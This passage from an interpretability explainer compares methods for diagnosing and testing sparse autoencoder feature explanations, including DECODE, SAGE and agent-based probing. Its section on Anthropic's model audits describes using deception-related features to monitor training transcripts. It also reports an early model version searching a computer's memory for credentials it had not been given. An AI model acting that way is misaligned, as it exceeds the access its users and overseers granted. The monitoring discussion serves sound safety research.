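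N is the number of explainers, Eₖ is the number with a phrase in group k, and Wₖ is the total weight of that group's phrases. Each explainer's phrases share a total weight of 1. Suppose two explainers write only "missing things", and the third writes "missing things" and "legal citations". The first group then has three explainers and a weight of 2.5. The second group adds nothing because it has only one explainer, so S is 2.5/3, or 0.83. If the third explainer had written only "legal citations", S would be 0.33.

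Explainers can agree and still be wrong, because misleading examples may lead all of them to the same mistake. Kim and colleagues therefore include the scores as a second check. But Llama 3.1 70B both scores the explanations and writes one of them, so the two checks are not fully independent.

An expert uses DECODE in three stages:

1. The expert compares pairs of features whose directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, looking for pairs that divide one concept arbitrarily.
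2. The expert decides whether the explanations of each remaining feature fit its examples. Features with an average score below 0.35 go straight to the last stage.
3. For each feature with poor explanations, the expert looks for a pattern that the explainers missed. If there is one, the explainers are at fault. If the examples have no pattern, the feature is.

Comparing pairs of features exposes faults that you can't see when reading each feature alone. The "sta" feature (13143) has a close neighbour, feature 13256, that activates only on "state". The explanation "references to 'state'" is accurate for the neighbour. One expert saw the arbitrary boundary between the two only after reading their examples side by side. This looks like absorption, though the expert judged it from the examples and did not trace its cause.

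Experts couldn't read all 16,384 features this way, so they label a small number by hand and a classifier labels the rest. In the last two stages, the classifier's input is 11 numbers per feature, which summarise the scores, the agreement among explainers and the activations. It isn't given text at any stage. DECODE first gives the experts typical cases to label, then those the classifier is least certain about, and finally those where two other classifiers disagree with it.

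### What the experts found

Three researchers with between one and three years of experience in interpretability each spent about two hours on the task. These are their final counts, including the classifier's labels:

| Diagnosis | Meaning | At fault | Expert P1 | Expert P2 | Expert P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The explanations fit the examples | Neither | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
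| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | Feature | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Features | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Missed syntax | The explainers missed a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | Explainers | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The explainers missed a shared topic or tone | Explainers | 731 | 243 | 590 |

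Between 45% and 51% of the features were well explained, and noisy activation accounted for 84–89% of the failures. If these figures are right, better explainers could help with only 5–9% of the features. Kim and colleagues conclude that most of the problems require retraining the SAE and that refining the explainers' prompts would not fix them.

The experts' labels are a small part of the evidence for this, because each expert gave a final diagnosis by hand to only 85 to 106 features, less than 1% of the total. Their hand labels from the last stage are consistent with it. They attributed 61 of the 81 failures they diagnosed there (75%) to noisy activation and 20 to the explainers. But DECODE did not select these features at random, so the 75% is not an estimate for the whole SAE.

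Noisy activation is also hard to confirm from only 20 examples. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features, and features best understood through their effect on the output, may need a category of their own. Parkhamchuk and Payne report a feature of the second kind, which one of their experts found predicts a next token related to applications. This could be hard to see from the activating text alone.

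The categories available to an auditor also affect the diagnosis. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted the failed explanations in their audit into four categories, all of which described faults in the explanation. An auditor who used those categories on DECODE's noisy features could not have recorded that a feature was at fault.

### How accurate the diagnoses are

Kim and colleagues checked the labels on the 233 features for which at least one expert had made a final diagnosis by hand. One of the study's authors and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled these features separately. The author then consulted the model's reasons and decided the reference labels without seeing the experts' choices.

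The comparison uses F1, which combines two measures of accuracy for each diagnosis:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Here p is precision and r is recall, the share of features with a given diagnosis that a method finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the five diagnoses, so each counts equally even though the reference set has only 11 cases of missed context and 16 of missed syntax.

A rule based only on DECODE's default thresholds found 10% of the noisy features and labelled another 58% as well explained. That 10% recall limits its F1 for noisy features to at most 0.18, even with perfect precision. The experts' sessions, which include the classifier's labels, found 67–87% of the noisy features.

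The rule did better than the experts on the other large categories. It found 84% of the well-explained features (experts found 55–75%) and 77% of the incoherent splits (experts found 23–44%). Its cutoff for a good explanation was an average score of 0.35, below the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing. A higher cutoff would probably have caught more noisy features but rejected more good explanations.

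| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Default score thresholds | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier's labels | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts, with the classifiers' labels | 0.50–0.54 |
| All three experts | 0.62 |
| One expert, hand labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's labels only | 0.23–0.29 |

Most of the improvement from one expert to three comes from replacing the classifier's labels with hand labels, rather than from pooling opinions. Together, the three experts had labelled every feature in the reference set by hand, so the group's result contains no classifier labels. The group scored 0.62, about the same as a single expert's hand labels. Compared with the three separate sessions, using hand labels wherever they existed added 158 correct labels in total, while majority voting added nine.

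The 0.62 therefore applies only to features that an expert has read. For the other 16,151 features, the classifier's scores of 0.23–0.29 are a better guide, though they may be too low because DECODE deliberately sent the experts difficult cases. Kim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to identify the main source of failure but unreliable for individual features, especially for distinguishing missed syntax from missed context.

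The reference labels reflect one author's understanding of the categories, and reading the model's reasons may have influenced that author's decisions. Kim and colleagues do not treat the labels as ground truth.

### Reading the examples first

The experts read the explanations at different stages, and this seems to have affected their judgement. P1 and P3 looked for a pattern in the activating examples before reading the explanations, while P2 read the explanations first.

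For feature 10361, the explainers had agreed on "missing". P2 searched the examples for this word, found few matches and decided that the explanation needed revision. Looking more closely in the last stage, P2 noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the diagnosis to well explained. P2 reversed two more decisions in the same way.

This is an example of anchoring, in which the first piece of information someone receives has too much influence on their conclusions. The explanation was right, but P2 took it too literally and rejected it. People usually worry more that an explanation will make readers see a pattern that isn't there.

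For feature 582, by contrast, P1 could not find a pattern in the examples and turned to the explanations, which suggested "careful examination of records". P1 then reread the examples, found several that did not fit, and decided that the explanation needed revision. P1's earlier failure to find a pattern was a reason to be suspicious of one that became visible only after reading the explanation.

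Kim and colleagues recommend that tools enforce this order, showing the evidence before the explanations. The main argument for it is that agreement between a reader and an explainer is then more informative. If both arrive at "absence" from the same examples, they have made two separate interpretations, whereas a reader who starts with the explanation and finds it plausible has mostly repeated the explainer's work. DECODE itself follows this order only in part, because its stage for comparing pairs displays the highest-scoring explanation above the examples.

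The evidence is thin, consisting of three reversed decisions by one person. The experts chose their own order, so P2 may have differed from the others in some other way. An explanation can also alert readers to something they would have missed, particularly a surface pattern, which P3 found easier to overlook than a pattern of meaning. A good compromise is to write one's own explanation before reading the existing one.

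People who read the examples first can still find patterns in noise, as the annotators of BERT's random sentence sets did. They are also limited to the same fixed sample. P3 wanted to type in new text to see whether a feature would activate, because P3 could not answer some questions from the stored examples.

### Four kinds of new text

Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their AI agent a tool for this purpose, which turned out to be its most useful one. In one case, the agent tested whether a feature responded to the word "video" in general. It wrote sentences about music videos and predicted that they would not activate the feature. The results showed that the feature is about recorded evidence.

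The tool supports four strategies. The music videos come from Parkhamchuk and Payne, but the sentences in this table are invented to show how each strategy could test the explanation "recorded evidence":

| Test | Example | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: text that fits | "Police released footage of the robbery" | No activation |
| Negative: text that does not fit | "The band shot its music video in Spain" | Strong activation |
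| Contrastive: a pair that differs in one respect | "The jury watched the video of the attack" and "The class watched the video of the circus" | Similar activation on both |
| Adversarial: text designed to break the explanation | "Her phone had recorded every word of the threat" | Any result that the explanation fails to predict |

Each test covers a weakness of the others. If every positive text contained the word "video", those texts alone would support the explanation "video" almost as well as "recorded evidence". A music video is a better negative test than an unrelated subject such as a recipe. The adversarial sentence leaves out both the word "video" and any visual recording, so it tests whether the feature also responds to sound recordings.

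What a contrastive pair should change depends on the explanation being tested. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical distinction should keep following that distinction when the words change, while a feature for a particular word need not stay active when that word is replaced. Replacing "video" with "footage" is therefore a fair test of the explanation "recorded evidence" but not of "the word 'video'".

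The agent corrected some of the explanations that failed the audit. For one feature, the original explainer had pointed to the preposition "on", but the agent found that the feature responds to nouns related to television. In some runs, however, the agent found a correct explanation and later replaced it with a worse one. A run could last 350,000 tokens, and early findings were lost among later ones. The final explanations improved when the agent saved its observations and reread them before writing.

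The agent rarely tested what a feature does to the output, because those tests could not raise the explanation's score. The method cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so running it on an SAE with 16,384 features would cost roughly $6,400 to $28,000. That makes it more suitable for a shortlist of features than for a whole SAE.

### SAGE and repeated testing

SAGE makes such tests the core of the explanation process. Han and colleagues give GPT-5 several roles. It reads a feature's ten strongest examples and proposes several explanations, including at least one about text that should not activate the feature. For each explanation, it then writes a test text, which the researchers run through the model under study. The activation determines what happens next:

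- If the text activates the feature strongly, as predicted, SAGE accepts the explanation.
- If the match is partial, it refines the explanation and writes a new test.
- If the result contradicts the prediction, it keeps the explanation for now and writes a different text to find out why.
- If repeated tests fail, it rejects the explanation.

SAGE stops when it has accepted or rejected every explanation, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. It then combines the accepted explanations. If two of them cover separate patterns, the combined explanation describes a polysemantic feature.

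One Gemma 2 2B feature had an explanation about multithreading and locks in code. SAGE confirmed that the feature activates on locks in Python, C++ and Java code, but not on "He turned the lock on the door." The original explanation was roughly right, but the test ruled out a feature that responds to the word "lock" in any context.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's explanations with ones made by Neuronpedia's method, also using GPT-5. They measured generative accuracy, the share of sentences written from an explanation that activate the feature to more than half its highest recorded level. They also measured predictive accuracy, which is the simulation score on unused text. These are averages over the four layers they tested in each model:

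| Model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia's method | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia's method | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE's gains in generative accuracy are large, but it selects explanations by a similar test, keeping those whose generated texts activate the feature. Generative accuracy also favours narrow explanations. If a feature responds to several words, an explanation that names only the strongest one could score perfectly. Predictive accuracy penalises such omissions, and SAGE's gains on it are much smaller. The study covers only 120 features, ten per layer.

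For Qwen3-4B, about 60% of the sentences written from SAGE's explanations still missed the cutoff, even after repeated testing. Each time a serious attempt to improve an explanation fails, the explanation is less likely to be at fault. However, the cutoff may be too strict for features that often activate at moderate levels.

Testing can also produce an accurate explanation of a feature that few people would want. SAGE's account of one Qwen feature includes the lower-case word "amnesty" along with "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but excludes "Amsterdam", "hamster" and plurals. This account may be correct but little more than a list. If someone found a simpler rule, perhaps based on how the model splits these words into tokens, the explanation would be at fault.

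### How Anthropic uses features in model audits

Anthropic used SAE features in its alignment assessments of new models in 2026, starting with the one in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card. The Claude Mythos Preview system card describes the checks in more detail. The researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour by comparing activations on contrasting pairs of texts. They then recorded each feature's maximum activation in transcripts from training and flagged those in the 99th percentile of a comparison set.

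A high activation was not enough to make a transcript concerning, so the researchers used Claude to sort the flagged transcripts into groups. They removed those in which the feature had activated for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story that involved it. People then read the most concerning groups. The explanation "deception" may fit all of these transcripts equally well, so even if it is correct, an auditor may not be able to tell from it whether the model is deceiving anyone.

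In one example from the system card, Claude was answering questions about its own situation, and features for fake smiles and hidden struggle activated when it wrote about not wanting to perform emotions it doesn't feel. Anthropic notes that these activations do not obviously indicate anything beyond the literal content of the text.

Steering provided a different check. In one transcript, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Moderately amplifying the feature made the model refuse more often, though it should have increased the searching if the feature simply promoted unsafe actions. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means rather than refusing. The feature's name fits the text on which it activates but doesn't predict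 either result.

This kind of work is still slow. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuits Updates* (2026), by Anthropic's interpretability team, calls studying transcripts through feature activations "unwieldy". Even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations, and many features concern syntax or particular words.

The update also describes an attempt to change the features themselves by training an SAE on the average vector for a whole turn of conversation. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active ordinary features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the most active new one was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A judge model chose the new features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for identifying a turn among ten, with 74% accuracy compared to 95% for ordinary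 features, which often capture the turn's exact words.

### A procedure for one feature

These steps take much longer than the minute or so that DECODE's experts spent on each feature, so they are best kept for features that matter to a conclusion.

1. Hide the explanation and read about 20 activating examples from all levels of activation, with enough surrounding text to understand them. Write down what they have in common. If nothing stands out, read more examples from other sources and check the promoted tokens. A coherent group of promoted tokens suggests that the feature needs an explanation of its output. If there is still no pattern, treat the feature as noisy for now.

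2. Read the existing explanation and compare it with your own. If they agree, test that explanation. If they disagree, write texts that fit only one of them and keep the explanation that better predicts the activations. If neither does, return to the examples.

3. Write at least ten texts that fit the explanation but vary in subject and wording. If only some activate the feature, look for what those have in common, narrow the explanation and write ten new texts. If these work, the old explanation was too broad. If the failures remain and follow no rule, suspect the feature.

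4. Run the texts that failed and see which features with similar directions are active on them. If another feature takes over on an arbitrary part of the concept, as with "state", rewording will not help. The options are to use the features together or to train a linear probe for the concept.

5. Write negative, contrastive and adversarial texts. When one activates the feature unexpectedly, change one element at a time to find the cause. If a broader explanation covers the new case and passes step 3 again, the old one was too narrow. If the feature responds to two unrelated patterns that each pass the tests, it is polysemantic. An explanation that lists both can then be correct, but an activation alone won't show which pattern is present.

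6. Stop revising and test the final explanation on natural text that played no part in writing it, including weak activations and examples from similar features. If it fails only on weak activations, it may still be safe to use above a threshold. If it fails more widely, it probably fits only the texts written to test it.

7. If the intended use depends on the model's behaviour, amplify the feature and remove its normal contribution in several contexts. If neither has the expected effect, keep the explanation as an account of what activates the feature, and don't use it to explain what the model does.
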